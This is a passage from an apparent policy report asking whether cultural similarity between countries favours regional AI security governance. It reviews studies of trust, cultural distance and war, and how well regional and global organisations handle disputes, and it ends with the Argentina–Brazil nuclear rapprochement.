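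That pattern shows how much trust depends on a country's general reputation. Premise three instead concerns whether two peoples trust each other more than their general reputations would suggest because of what they have in common. Guiso and colleagues found that they do. Trust was higher between populations with similar religions, genetics (a rough sign of common ancestry) or physical appearance, and lower between countries with a history of fighting each other.

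Past wars complicate the argument for regional governance. Neighbouring countries have had more opportunity to fight, so sharing a border can reduce trust even as a common religion increases it. Europe has the strongest regional institutions in the world, but its peoples still differ greatly in how much they trust one another.

Guiso and colleagues found that two countries traded less and invested less in each other when the people of one trusted those of the other less, even when the analysis accounted for the characteristics of both countries. The effect was stronger for goods that require more trust, perhaps because buyers rely on a seller's word when they can't easily check what they are getting. By analogy, cultural ties should help most with security agreements that are hard to verify.

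Trade can also create trust, so to separate cause from effect, economists often look only at differences in trust that come from older sources, such as religion or ancestry, which today's trade can't have caused. When Guiso and colleagues did this, the estimated effect of trust on trade doubled or tripled.

The method assumes that religion and ancestry affect trade only through trust. That is doubtful, because people who share a religion may also have similar tastes and laws, or long-standing networks of merchants. Those advantages could account for part of the larger estimate. The link between cultural similarity and trust doesn't depend on this assumption and seems more secure, at least within Europe.

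### From citizens to officials

None of the participants in these studies was negotiating on behalf of a country, and the most obvious difference is the size of the stakes. Romano and colleagues' results were much the same whether players received small sums or used imaginary money, but this doesn't show what would happen with large sums. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012) analysed the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which contestants often played for large sums, and found that they cooperated less as the stakes rose. The study isn't about nationality, so it doesn't show whether favouritism towards similar people changes with the stakes. It does suggest that the amount of cooperation in small-stakes games is a poor guide to what governments would do when their security is at risk.

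Senior security officials also differ from the general population in that they tend to be well educated and male. Romano and colleagues found slightly less favouritism among better-educated people and slightly more among men, so these two effects would partly cancel out.

More importantly, most of these players knew only their partner's nationality, whereas governments know much more about each other, so cultural similarity should matter less to officials than it did in the games. But stereotypes can still affect how officials interpret the evidence, as Hemmer and Katzenstein argue they did when American diplomats planned postwar alliances in Asia.

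Citizens' trust in other countries could also affect their governments through politics. An elected leader who gives sensitive information to a country that voters distrust may lose votes, even if officials think the arrangement is safe. Surveys like the one Guiso and colleagues used may therefore be better evidence of which agreements a public will accept than of which partners its government considers reliable.

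## Statistical studies of cultural distance and war

Experiments and surveys show how citizens treat foreigners. To study governments, researchers have examined two centuries of wars and armed threats and asked whether culturally close states are more peaceful towards each other. Some conclude that they are, while others conclude that such states fight more.

### How the studies compare states

Each observation in these studies is a pair of states, often in a particular year. Researchers score each pair for cultural distance and check whether the two states had a conflict. Most use data from the Correlates of War project, which go back to 1816 and rate hostility from 0 to 5. Many count any conflict at level 3 or above, where a state at least made a show of military force. Level 5 is a war with more than 1,000 battle deaths. The conflicts counted therefore range from armed disputes over fishing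 to world wars.

Conflict is rare even on this broad definition. *War and Relatedness* (Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2013) examined 13,175 pairs of countries, of which 5.6% had a conflict at some point between 1816 and 2001 and 2.1% had a war. A reported 20% or 30% change in risk due to culture is therefore a small change in absolute terms.

The researchers then estimate how the risk varies with cultural distance among pairs that are otherwise similar. Neighbours tend to be culturally close, but they also have borders to dispute and armies within reach, so a study that ignored geography would make cultural closeness look dangerous. A study that ignored trade could make closeness look safer than it is, because culturally close countries tend to trade more, and Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, find that trade makes conflict less likely and less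 intense. Researchers also adjust for regime type, because democracies rarely fight each other.

### Huntington's clash of civilizations

The political scientist Samuel Huntington prompted much of this research with an article in 1993 and a book in 1996. He divided the world, mainly by religion, into about nine civilizations, including Western, Islamic, Hindu and Slavic-Orthodox ones. He expected the most dangerous conflicts after the Cold War to be between civilizations rather than within them. If he was right, starting AI security governance in a culturally uniform region would be much safer than starting with a global conference.

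Huntington relied on historical examples, but Gartzke and Gleditsch's *Identity and Conflict* (2006) shows how examples can mislead. In its data, 63% of disputes were between states from different civilizations, but this doesn't support Huntington, because 84% of all pairs of states are of this kind. Disputes broke out in 0.40% of the yearly observations for these pairs, compared with 1.21% for pairs within a civilization. That comparison is also unfair, since states in the same civilization are often neighbours.

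Studies that adjust for such differences mostly contradict Huntington too. In *Clash of Civilizations, or Realism and Liberalism Déjà Vu?*, Russett, Oneal and Cox (2000) found that borders, alliances, relative power, democracy and trade explained disputes from 1950 to 1992 much better than civilizations did. Huntington replied that his prediction was about the world after the Cold War.

Gartzke and Gleditsch had data up to 2001, so they could test Huntington's prediction. For two otherwise typical bordering states, they estimated the yearly risk of a dispute after 1992 at 1.3% if one was Christian and the other Muslim, 1.3% if both were Christian, and 3.2% if both were Muslim. The risk for Christian–Muslim pairs had been higher, at 3.1%, from 1986 to 1991. The pattern Huntington predicted had not appeared by 2001, though a decade of data is not much and a few studies do support him.

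Huntington's categories are also a problem. He put Catholics and Protestants in one civilization, despite their long history of religious wars, but put Orthodox Christians in another. Gartzke and Gleditsch suspect that this reflects the fighting in the Balkans at the time he was writing. If someone draws cultural boundaries where wars have occurred, we should expect to find wars along them.

#### Religion, language and ethnic group

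Gartzke and Gleditsch instead recorded each state's main religion, language and ethnic group. The odds of a new dispute were about a third lower when two states shared a religion, but about 50% higher when they shared a language and more than a third higher when they shared an ethnic group. States that shared all three had roughly 40% higher odds than states that shared none. Henderson (1998), in *The democratic peace through the lens of culture, 1820-1989*, had found the same pattern in wars from an earlier period, but had also found that joint democracy outweighed all three cultural ties.

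Gartzke and Gleditsch estimated much larger effects for geography. A common border multiplied the odds of a dispute by more than seven, even after they adjusted for the distance between capitals. Members of a regional body often share borders, so they start with a much higher risk of conflict than a common religion could offset. That risk gives them more reason to set up hotlines, but it hardly suggests that they will trust each other.

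Borders that divide a people seem especially dangerous. The odds of a dispute doubled if the largest language group in one state was the second largest in the other. *Future Is History*, a study of Europe after Napoleon, found more territorial claims and armed disputes where a national group could plausibly claim that it had once been united but no longer was. In such cases, a shared identity may lead a government to threaten a neighboring state because it cares about the people living there.

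The effect of shared religion also depended on the religion. Pairs of Christian states had fewer disputes than pairs with different religions, but pairs of Muslim or Buddhist states had more. When Gartzke and Gleditsch controlled for how similarly states voted at the UN, Christian pairs no longer had fewer disputes. They conclude that a shared culture reduces conflict only where states have also developed some sense of community. However, if religion is partly why states vote alike, controlling for votes hides some of its effect.

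### Common ancestry and war

Spolaore and Wacziarg used a more unusual measure, the genetic distance between populations, which compares how common certain gene variants are in each. The genes are "neutral", meaning they change at random and not because they help people survive. Differences build up fairly steadily after two populations separate, so genetic distance indicates how long ago they had common ancestors. Among the 42 populations in the data, the Danes and the English are the closest, at 0.002, and the Mbuti of central Africa and Papua New Guineans are the furthest apart, at 0.457. Spolaore and Wacziarg matched these populations to countries' ethnic groups and calculated the average genetic distance for each pair of countries.

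They propose that parents pass on beliefs, habits and tastes along with their genes, so populations that separated recently should still have a lot in common. As support, they cite research in which genetically closer European populations gave more similar answers to 430 questions about values. They don't suggest that the genes themselves make people fight.

But genetic distance is an imperfect proxy for culture because people can adopt a language or religion from groups they aren't closely related to. Hungarians speak the language of their former Magyar rulers, and people in many former colonies speak English, French or Spanish. Genetic distance has a correlation of only 0.20 with linguistic distance and 0.17 with religious distance. South Africa also counts as very distant from Europe because most South Africans are of African descent, even though a white elite led the country into its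 wars with European powers.

#### How large the effect is

In the raw figures, more than half of all wars were between countries in the most closely related quarter of pairs. Only ten were between pairs in the least related quarter, and South Africa fought in seven of those.

Much of this pattern comes from geography. Before adjustments, an increase of one standard deviation in genetic distance (a typical difference between pairs of countries) was associated with a 69% lower chance of ever having a conflict. After Spolaore and Wacziarg adjusted for geography and colonial history, the figure fell to 24%. For an average pair, a 24% reduction would lower the chance of any conflict in nearly two centuries from about 5.6% to 4.3%.

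The 24% estimate rose to 37% when they used the populations that lived in each country in 1500 to correct for errors and later migration. It fell to between 7% and 9% when they analysed each year separately and adjusted for democracy, alliances and other changing conditions. The direction of the effect was the same on every continent they tested and after the Cold War, although the result for Asia was not statistically significant. Related populations seem to have fought more, but the effect may be quite modest.

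In a possible exception that would help regionalists, Spolaore and Wacziarg found some evidence that, among countries that share a border, related populations fought less than unrelated ones. They warn against reading much into this because there are few such pairs.

### Rival goods and shared goods

Spolaore and Wacziarg explain their result by distinguishing between two kinds of dispute. In the first, two people have one ham sandwich and one chicken sandwich between them. If both prefer ham, they may fight over it, but if their tastes differ, each can have the sandwich they want. In the second, two people have to share a television. If they have the same tastes, they will happily watch the same programme, but if their tastes differ, they may fight over the remote control.

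Territory, oil fields and ports are rival goods for states, because only one state can have them. A policy against climate change is a shared good, because all countries live with the result. If similar people want similar things, they should compete more over rival goods and agree more readily about shared ones.

Spolaore and Wacziarg's model makes this more exact. Suppose there are two types of territory, and each population prefers one of them. A new population inherits its parent population's preference 90% of the time. Two populations with the same parent will then have the same preference 82% of the time, compared with 70% for two that share only a grandparent. The losses from war are large enough that states fight only when both prefer the type of territory in dispute. When their preferences match, the disputed territory is the type they prefer half the time, so the chance of war is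 41% for the closer pair and 35% for the more distant one. If each pair instead had to choose a single policy to share, the closer pair would disagree 18% of the time and the more distant pair 30%.

If the distinction also holds for AI, culture could have opposite effects on different issues. Advanced chips are rival goods, because a chip in one country's data centre is unavailable to others, while protection from a runaway AI system is a shared good. Culturally similar countries might therefore compete harder for chips but agree more easily on how cautious to be. This is an inference from a theory about land and resources, and none of these researchers tested it on AI. Real negotiations would also mix the two issues, since a limit on training models affects who benefits from having the most chips.

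The evidence for the theory is weaker than the evidence for the finding it explains. Spolaore and Wacziarg found that related populations had more disputes over territory, as the theory predicts, but also more disputes over other issues, such as another country's policies or form of government. Their explanation has also changed. *War and Relatedness* (2009) proposed that related populations interact more and so find more to argue about. The published version (Spolaore and Wacziarg 2016) added that rulers prefer to conquer people similar to their own because those people will disagree with them less about how to govern, and supported this with evidence on conflicts over natural resources and on territorial changes.

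Conflicts within countries fit the theory better. Groups in one country have to share a government and many policies, so cultural differences should cause more trouble there. *Cultural Distance Between Subnational Regions is Associated With Higher Conflict*, which uses surveys from 95 countries, found the association its title describes.

### Evidence that closeness brings peace

Bove and Gokmen (2017), in *Cultural Distance and Interstate Conflicts*, found that greater cultural distance between countries went with more conflict, the opposite of Spolaore and Wacziarg's conclusion. They argue that earlier researchers lost too much information by classifying pairs of countries only as culturally the same or different, so they used five continuous measures instead. Two compare features of the countries' languages, two use Hofstede's scores for national values, and one uses the World Values Survey.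 All five measures showed the association in their main analysis of disputes since 1950, though the result for official languages was not statistically significant.

They estimate the effect at between 10% and 129% of the average risk. The range is wide partly because each figure is for a one-unit increase in distance, and the measures use different units. One unit of language distance is the whole scale, from identical languages to languages with no features in common, whereas pairs of countries often differ by one unit or more on the Hofstede scores. Converted roughly to increases of one standard deviation, the effects are about 13% for widely spoken languages, 9% and 13% for the two Hofstede measures, and 44% for the World Values Survey. The first three are not much larger than Spolaore and Wacziarg's yearly estimates, which are in the opposite direction.

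The 129% figure (44% after conversion) deserves little weight because it rests on 4,568 observations, compared with about 200,000 for the language measures, and Bove and Gokmen advise caution. The language results are not very stable either, and disappeared under one alternative statistical method. Cultural distance had no effect on whether a dispute escalated once it had begun.

Omelicheva and Carter (2019) also used the World Values Survey and found fewer disputes between culturally similar states from 1981 to 2010. The specific values they studied, such as autonomy and equality, seemed to strengthen the peace between democracies. This is better evidence for cooperation among countries with similar political values than among countries that share a language or religion.

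#### Shared folktales

*Brave Old World* (D'Amato and Russo, 2025) comes closest to measuring what people usually mean by a common heritage. D'Amato and Russo used a catalogue of about 2,500 motifs, the basic elements of traditional stories, from 958 ethnic groups. A program compared the wording of the motifs, so that slightly different versions of a story could still count as similar. D'Amato and Russo then averaged the results for each pair of countries, weighting them by the size of the countries' ethnic groups. Austria and Switzerland score 0.86 out of 1, while Latvia and the Central African Republic score 0.02.

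*On the Historical Roots of Interstate Conflicts* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, found that countries with more stories in common had fewer conflicts with each other between 1816 and 2010. Moving from the lower quartile of similarity (Angola and Australia) to the upper quartile (Mexico and Spain) was associated with a 34% lower risk of conflict. The figure fell to 24% when the analysis included only the groups native to each country.

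D'Amato and Russo think that peoples with similar stories have similar expectations about promises and punishment, so they are less likely to misjudge each other when they bargain. To test this, they measured similarity in two groups of motifs, one about cooperation (subjects like promises, betrayal and reputation) and one about war and armies. Similarity in the cooperation motifs predicted less conflict, but similarity in the war motifs didn't predict conflict either way. This fits their explanation, but the cooperation measure is so close to the measure based on all motifs (a correlation of 0.86) that the test is weak evidence about which stories matter.

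The folktale study has an important advantage over surveys because modern wars are unlikely to have changed centuries-old stories, while a war can change the values that people report afterwards. The stories could still reflect ancient trade or migration routes that affect relations today, although D'Amato and Russo adjust for many geographic features and for fixed differences between countries.

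### Why the results disagree

The table sets out the main results. The percentages compare different changes in closeness, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Years | What counts as closeness | What closer pairs did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson | 1820–1989 | Religion, ethnicity, language | Fewer wars with similar religions, more with similar ethnicity or language |
| Gartzke and Gleditsch | 1950–2001 | Main religion, ethnic group, language | Fewer disputes with the same religion, more with the same ethnic group or language |
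| Spolaore and Wacziarg | 1816–2001 | Recent common ancestry | More conflict: 24% over the whole period, 7–9% in yearly data |
| Bove and Gokmen | 1950–2001 | Language features, surveyed values | Less conflict, by about 9–44% where significant |
| D’Amato and Russo | 1816–2010 | Folktales | Less conflict, by 34% |

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from their use of different measures. D'Amato and Russo included genetic distance and folktales in the same analysis and found that each had an independent effect. Common ancestry was associated with more conflict, and common stories with less. India and Pakistan, for example, have closely related populations but fairly different oral traditions, and they have fought repeatedly. Whether two peoples kept exchanging ideas after they separated may matter more than their common origin.

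But the findings on language and religion, the ties people mention most often, are mixed. A common religion was associated with fewer disputes in Gartzke and Gleditsch's study but more in Spolaore and Wacziarg's, which used a finer classification of religions and more controls. Gartzke and Gleditsch associated a common language with more disputes, while Spolaore and Wacziarg found no separate effect of language once they accounted for ancestry. Bove and Gokmen's results link similar languages to peace, but their measures compare the features of languages rather than whether people can understand each other. D'Amato and Russo found no robust effect of either religion or language.

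The choice of period explains less. Spolaore and Wacziarg found their effect in the years after 1946 as well, nearly the same years that Bove and Gokmen covered. The folktale effect, however, disappeared after 1990, the period most relevant to AI. All five studies in the table end by 2010, so they leave out Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a war between neighbours with much shared history.

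The samples also differ. Bove and Gokmen had Hofstede scores for fewer than half as many observations as they had language data for, and countries where researchers have run surveys may not be typical. This could explain some of the gap between the survey results and the others, but not the folktale result, because the folktale data cover most of the world.

Contact between neighbours is the hardest factor to rule out. Adjusting for geography removed about two-thirds of the raw effect of ancestry, and no list of controls can capture every way nearby peoples deal with each other. Still, the effect was slightly larger, at 27%, when Spolaore and Wacziarg left out all pairs with a common border, so border disputes alone can't explain it. The folktale effect was clearest among countries fairly near each other, which helps the case for regional governance.

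Cooperation may also make cultures more similar. Bonikowski (2010), in *Cross-National Interaction and Cultural Similarity*, followed 19 countries over ten years and found that trade and membership of the same international organisations strongly predicted how similar their cultures were. So when a study uses recent surveys, some of the apparent effect of culture on peace could come from peaceful relations making cultures more similar. Neighbours that are not yet culturally close might therefore become closer by cooperating.

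### Alliances, votes and shared organisations

Two countries can be at peace without cooperating. Latvia and the Central African Republic have probably never come close to war, but this is because they have little to do with each other. Governments that want joint rules on AI need partners that will sign agreements and keep them, and they can't identify those partners from a record of disputes.

D'Amato and Russo therefore looked at cooperation directly. Countries that shared more folktales spent more years as allies, traded more and voted more alike in the UN General Assembly. They also belonged to more of the same international organisations, including security organisations and those with formal rules and permanent staff. When they fought, they were more likely to end the conflict by negotiation.

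States with closer common ancestry tended to fight more, but they also tended to spend more years as allies, vote more alike and belong to more of the same organisations. Related peoples may have more dealings with each other, both friendly and hostile, as Spolaore and Wacziarg's 2009 explanation would suggest. If so, the studies of war weaken the regionalist case less than they first appear to, since two states can quarrel often and still build institutions together.

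These results support premise three better than anything in the studies of war, but a government usually risks little by casting a UN vote, and it can belong to an organisation without obeying its rules. *Same Difference*, a study of religion and the choice of allies, argues that cultural similarity is more useful to states whose own cultural identity is clear and prominent, so it might be less useful in a region as religiously mixed as Southeast Asia.

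Alliances offer a tougher test because members promise to take risks for each other. *Do birds of a feather deter better?* (Lee, Huygens and Mitchell, 2025) studied alliances from 1816 to 2011 and found that states were less likely to be the target of a dispute or war if their defensive allies were culturally similar. This held for alliances of democracies, such as NATO, and of autocracies, such as the Gulf Cooperation Council. Lee and colleagues believe that culturally similar allies handle their quarrels with each other better, which makes their promises more credible to outsiders.

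This suggests that a potential attacker expects culturally similar allies to keep their word, although the attacker may also be responding to other things those allies share. Allies promise to act against an outside enemy, whereas members of an AI security agreement would have to restrain their own developers and let others check that they do. A government that doubts its partners' restraint has more reason to cheat than one that faces a common enemy.

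## Statistical studies of regional and global organisations

Governments that don't fully trust each other can still cooperate through an organisation that hears their disputes and punishes cheating. If regional organisations do this better than global ones, there is a case for regional governance that doesn't depend on culture. There are too few disputes over AI to compare how well organisations handle them, but political scientists have compared how well they handle disputes over territory, the sea and rivers.

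### Disputes over land, sea and rivers

Hansen, Mitchell and Nemeth (2008), in *IO Mediation of Interstate Conflicts*, studied 1,690 peaceful attempts to settle disputes between states. The data cover territorial disputes from 1816 to 2001 and other disputes from 1900 to 2001. International organisations took an active part in 160 of the attempts, for instance by mediating or giving a ruling.

The data cover the Americas, Europe and the Middle East, but not ASEAN's region. Hansen and colleagues also count any organisation with members from more than one region as global. That makes NATO global, while a boundary commission whose only members are the United States and Mexico is regional. Some of the regional organisations' results may therefore be due to their small size.

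| Who helped | Reached an agreement | Kept the agreement | Agreement ended the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the two states talked alone) | 57% | 76% | 20% |
| A global organisation | 54% | 89% | 50% |
| A regional organisation | 58% | 86% | 34% |
| Another third party | 52% | 72% | 28% |

The last two columns cover only the attempts that led to an agreement. Regional and global organisations were about equally good at producing agreements, and no better than two states talking alone. But the agreements they helped to produce lasted better. Global organisations seem to have ended more disputes completely (22 of 44 agreements, against 19 of 56), but chance could explain a gap of that size (*p* is about 0.1).

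#### Three hypotheses

Hansen and colleagues suspected that other differences between organisations mattered more than whether they were regional or global. They expected organisations to succeed more often if their institutions were strong, or if their members had similar preferences or a long history of democracy.

Global organisations averaged 2.62 and regional ones 1.98 on a scale of institutional structure from 1 to 3. An organisation rated 1 holds meetings and may have a small secretariat, one rated 2 has formal rules and a bureaucracy to carry out policy, and one rated 3 can also arbitrate disputes or enforce its decisions. Regional organisations were more democratic. Their least democratic member had been a democracy for 36 years on average, compared with 9 years for global organisations. The preferences of regional organisations' members were only slightly more alike (0.72 against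 0.69, on a scale from −1 to 1).

The clearest result is that attempts to settle a dispute led to agreement more often when they used binding methods, in which a court or an arbitration panel decides the dispute. The estimated chance of an agreement was 57% for a non-binding attempt by a weak organisation, 81% for a binding attempt by a middling one and 94% for a binding attempt by a strong one. But strong institutions made no significant difference by themselves. The UN secretary-general, who has a large organisation but can only persuade, produced an agreement in one of 14 attempts (7%), while the International Court of Justice did so in 16 of 17 (94%).

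This comparison makes courts look more effective than they are, because a court that accepts a case nearly always issues a ruling, whereas a mediator can easily fail to get any agreement. Governments that agree to go to court have also often already decided to accept the ruling.

The evidence that democratic organisations do better is weaker. An organisation with at least one undemocratic member had an estimated 62% chance of producing an agreement, compared with 67% for one whose members had all been democratic for about 15 years. The effect disappeared when Hansen and colleagues controlled for the number of peace-promoting treaties and organisations that both disputants had joined. The European Union, one of the most democratic organisations in the data, succeeded in only two of its ten attempts, all of them in maritime disputes with little risk of violence.

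Similar preferences had no statistically significant effect. The estimated effect was large, with the probability of agreement rising from 46% in the least similar organisation to 78% in a perfectly similar one, but it was too uncertain to rule out chance. A second measure, based on UN votes, was not significant either, though it covered only 75 cases. The data can't settle whether similarity matters. The main measure also compares states' alliances, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a shared language or religion.

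### How easy cases can make an organisation look good

Suppose a regional and a global organisation are equally skilled, and each settles 80% of easy disputes and 30% of hard ones. If four-fifths of the regional organisation's cases are easy and four-fifths of the global one's are hard, the regional organisation will settle 70% of its cases and the global one only 40%. Someone who saw only the totals would think the regional organisation was much better.

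Hansen and colleagues tried to correct for this with a two-stage model. The first stage estimates the chance that an organisation gets involved in a dispute, and the second estimates whether the disputants then agree, allowing for unmeasured factors that affect both. Organisations were more likely to take part when a dispute mattered a great deal to both sides, which should make their cases harder to settle. But the unmeasured factors that led states to involve an organisation also seemed to make them more likely to agree. One such factor could be a government's private wish to end the dispute.

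How organisations begin creates a similar problem. States that already get on may build stronger organisations, which then get credit for peace that existed before them. However, *Trade, Conflicts, and Political Integration* found that countries with more disputes were more likely to form a deep trade agreement, such as a customs union or common market. If so, strong regional organisations start with members more prone to disputes, and a simple comparison would make them look less useful than they are.

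### Preventing disputes and shortening them

*Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?* (Boehmer, Gartzke and Nordstrom, 2004) examines whether organisations prevent armed disputes, rather than whether they help settle existing ones. It covers pairs of states from 1950 to 1991 and finds that only organisations at the top of the three-point scale of institutional strength reduced the chance of a new armed dispute between members. Weaker organisations made no difference. Disputes were also more likely when an organisation's members had more varied preferences, which supports the case for regional organisations more than the uncertain result on settling disputes does.

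Boehmer and colleagues explain this by arguing that governments may fight because they misjudge how far an opponent will go, and that an organisation able to impose sanctions makes such misjudgements less likely. Because sanctions are harmful, a government that accepts them rather than back down gives its opponent credible evidence that it is serious.

*Designing for Peace* (Haftel, 2007) gives a similar explanation but finds that much milder institutions help. Haftel compared regional economic organisations in the 1980s and 1990s and found less violent conflict where members cooperated on a wider range of economic issues and where senior officials met regularly. Both features let governments learn what their neighbours want and how strongly. The results held when Haftel allowed for the possibility that peace had produced the institutions. Haftel's later book, *Regional Economic Institutions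 and Conflict Mitigation* (2012), draws on 25 such organisations and a case study of ASEAN.

This is good evidence for regional meetings, but it doesn't favour regional organisations over global ones, because Haftel only compared regional organisations with each other. It suggests that neighbouring countries that want to discuss AI security might do better to add it to the agenda of a body that already handles trade and many other issues than to create a new body for AI alone.

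In *The Influence of International Organizations on Militarized Dispute Initiation and Duration*, Shannon, Morey and Boehmke studied disputes from 1950 to 2000. They found that two states with more shared memberships in international organisations were no less likely to start a dispute, but their disputes ended sooner. This remained true after they corrected for the kinds of states that get into disputes at all. Organisations able to enforce a settlement shortened disputes, while those that mainly provided information had no effect.

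Their example is the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras, which broke out even though both countries belonged to the same regional common market. Four days after El Salvador invaded, a committee of the Organization of American States called for a ceasefire and for Salvadoran troops to withdraw within 72 hours, but some kept advancing. At the end of July, the organization's foreign ministers considered a resolution to name El Salvador as the aggressor and impose sanctions on its coffee exports. El Salvador began to withdraw in early August.

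The two sets of findings may be compatible. Before a fight, a government's main problem may be that it doesn't know what its opponent will do. Once fighting has started, it knows more but may still fear that the opponent will use a ceasefire to regroup. A hotline for AI incidents would help with the first problem. It would do much less for two governments that have promised to stop attacking each other's networks but expect each other to cheat.

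### Mediators from the same region

*Regional Influences on Mediation Behavior*, a study of armed disputes between 1946 and 2000, found that disputants selected or accepted mediators from their own region more often than mediators from outside it. The study suggests that states in a region understand each other better and share security concerns. Within a region, powerful states and those that belonged to the same regional organisations as the disputants were more likely to mediate.

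But the study covers who mediates, so it can't show whether regional mediators get better results. A mediator may be chosen often without being effective. For example, a powerful neighbour may be hard to refuse, and it may offer to mediate because it has its own interest in the result.

Inman, Kishi and colleagues (2014) found in *Cultural Influences on Mediation in International Crises* that cultural difference between two adversaries affected whether anyone mediated in a crisis, but not whether tension fell. Their study is a fairly direct test of one part of premise three. It suggests that culture influences how governments enter talks more than what the talks achieve.

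### Organisations that exist mostly on paper

*Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) covers 70 international economic organisations, many of them regional, from 1948 to 2013. About 52% were functioning, 10% were effectively dead, and 38% were "zombies", which kept operating without making progress towards their goals.

Gray used a yearbook of international organisations to check which ones were active. She counted an active organisation as a zombie if its members traded less with each other than economists would expect from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and ties such as a common border or language. This test is rough because trade can be low for reasons outside an organisation's control. It also overlooks work outside trade. The Economic Community of West African States did little to free trade, but it began to intervene in civil wars in 1990, and many observers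 now consider its peacekeeping system the most effective in Africa.

The Arab Maghreb Union is a clearer case of failure, in which cultural ties and an existing institution were not enough to keep governments talking. Its five North African members are neighbours that share a language and a religion, but their leaders stopped meeting in 1994, when Libya refused to take over the presidency. An attempt to hold a summit in 2001 failed after Morocco's foreign minister stayed away, and the whole group did not meet again until 2012.

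A widely used dataset nevertheless records the union as existing continuously. Shannon and colleagues counted shared memberships using the same dataset, so they gave dormant organisations as much weight as active ones. They therefore probably underestimated the benefits of belonging to an active organisation.

#### Staff and independence

Gray attributes much of the difference between living and zombie organisations to their staff. An organisation does better if it can attract talented people and its secretariat has enough independence to carry out policy. Location affects recruitment. The Caribbean Community put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was fairly prosperous by regional standards, but Guyana later became poorer and Georgetown more violent. A 2012 report found the secretariat had trouble filling its senior posts.

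Governments might deliberately give an unpromising organisation a bad location and little power. Weak staff would then be a symptom of failure rather than its cause. Gray thinks this is unlikely because governments wouldn't rent offices and hire people for a body they expected to fail. That is reasonable for most organisations, but governments sometimes create one mainly to look active.

Staffing would be an even greater problem for a regional body that wanted to test AI models, because it would have to compete for engineers with AI companies as well as other organisations. Overlapping regional bodies would also compete with one another for the few specialists willing to work in government, so it might be better for them to share a technical team.

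In *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (2026), a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray argues that a stagnant organisation can preserve legal authority and working relationships that become useful when politics changes. She distinguishes organisations whose members have lost interest from those that lack capable staff. More money could help only the second kind. Summit attendance is one sign of members' interest. ISS Africa, a research institute, counted 37 presidents, vice-presidents and prime ministers at the 2025 summit of the 55-member African Union, two fewer than the year before.

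### What matters more than being regional

In a further test, Hansen and colleagues replaced the measures of democracy and preferences with a record of whether each organisation was regional. Regional organisations were more likely to produce an agreement, after allowing for their institutions and methods. Hansen and colleagues think that democratic members and similar preferences explain this. Since neither effect is firmly established, familiarity or small size could explain it just as well. Either way, regional organisations may have a modest advantage over global ones that use the same methods.

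The methods an organisation uses seem to matter more. The evidence is strongest for using binding procedures to settle disputes, and the power to enforce decisions helps prevent conflicts and shorten them. The next strongest evidence is for regular meetings of senior officials. This evidence is good, but it comes from regional economic bodies, not from a comparison with global ones. The evidence for capable and independent staff comes mainly from economic organisations, though such staff should matter at least as much for technical work on AI.

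Hansen and colleagues also found that organisations were more likely to produce an agreement when their major powers had similar foreign policies (*p* = 0.018), a clearer result than for members in general. Differences in foreign policy are therefore a serious handicap for any AI body that includes both the United States and China. However, an organisation can survive losing a powerful member. Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that the departure of a region's dominant state can lead the remaining members to reform.

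The nearest equivalent of a binding procedure for AI security would be a panel that decides whether a member has broken a testing rule or hidden an incident. Neighbouring states or a small coalition could set one up, but the panel would need evidence from inside AI companies, which is harder to get than a map of a disputed river.

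## Case histories of regional arms control and crisis management

In 1991 Argentina and Brazil created a joint agency whose inspectors could enter uranium plants that each country had once kept secret. A panel on AI security would need similar access. With a case history, we can trace how two rivals came to accept such inspections, which we can't learn from averages over hundreds of disputes.

Four cases help show whether cultural ties lead to cooperation. Argentina and Brazil have similar cultures and cooperated. The Cold War blocs in Europe were enemies with opposed political systems, yet they also agreed to inspections. ASEAN's members differ widely in culture and have a mixed record. The Gulf Arab monarchies share a language and a religion, but three of them blockaded Qatar. The cases can be compared by how close the cultures were, what threat the members shared, who verified compliance,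 what outside powers did and what resulted.

### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil inherited their rivalry from the Spanish and Portuguese empires. They fought their last war in the 1820s, and the peace treaty made Uruguay a buffer state between them. In the 1950s Argentina began to develop nuclear technology and Brazil soon followed. Carasales (1995), an Argentine ambassador, writes in *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement* that each did so mainly to keep up with the other. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, reserved a board seat for the most advanced country in each region. Nobody could decide which of the two was more advanced, so they took turns holding the seat.

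Argentina and Brazil both refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. By the early 1980s, both were learning to enrich uranium in plants that no foreign inspector could enter. Enrichment makes fuel for reactors and, taken further, material for bombs, so an outsider couldn't easily tell what the plants were for.

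Carasales's claim that neither Argentina nor Brazil ever started a weapons programme seems too simple. Drawing on archives and interviews, Bandarra (2025) reports in *“A verification cotton” between crystals* that a secret Brazilian air force project included studies of nuclear explosives. In Argentina, a small group of officers pursued plutonium explosives between 1975 and 1983, though in a less organised way.

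#### From presidential visits to a joint agency

Brazil and Argentina had to settle a dispute over water before they could cooperate on nuclear energy. Brazil was building the Itaipu dam on the Paraná River, and Argentina feared that it would ruin plans for another dam downstream. In 1974 Brazil's foreign minister sent President Ernesto Geisel a memorandum recommending nuclear cooperation with Argentina. Geisel wrote on it that cooperation would have to wait until the two countries had resolved pending issues, including Itaipu. They reached an agreement on the dams in October 1979. Seven months later João Figueiredo became the first Brazilian president in more than four decades to visit Argentina, where he signed a nuclear cooperation agreement.

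The Falklands War of 1982 brought Brazil and Argentina closer. Brazil was officially neutral, but it took over Argentina's consular work in Britain and made it harder for British warships to refuel. By 1984 Argentine military academies had stopped teaching that Brazil was the most likely enemy, according to *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor, 2015).

The governments also began to share secrets. Before Argentina announced publicly in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, it told Brazil, and Brazil did the same for Argentina in 1987. That year President Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina showed President José Sarney of Brazil the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. Sarney invited Alfonsín to Brazil's plant at Iperó in 1988.

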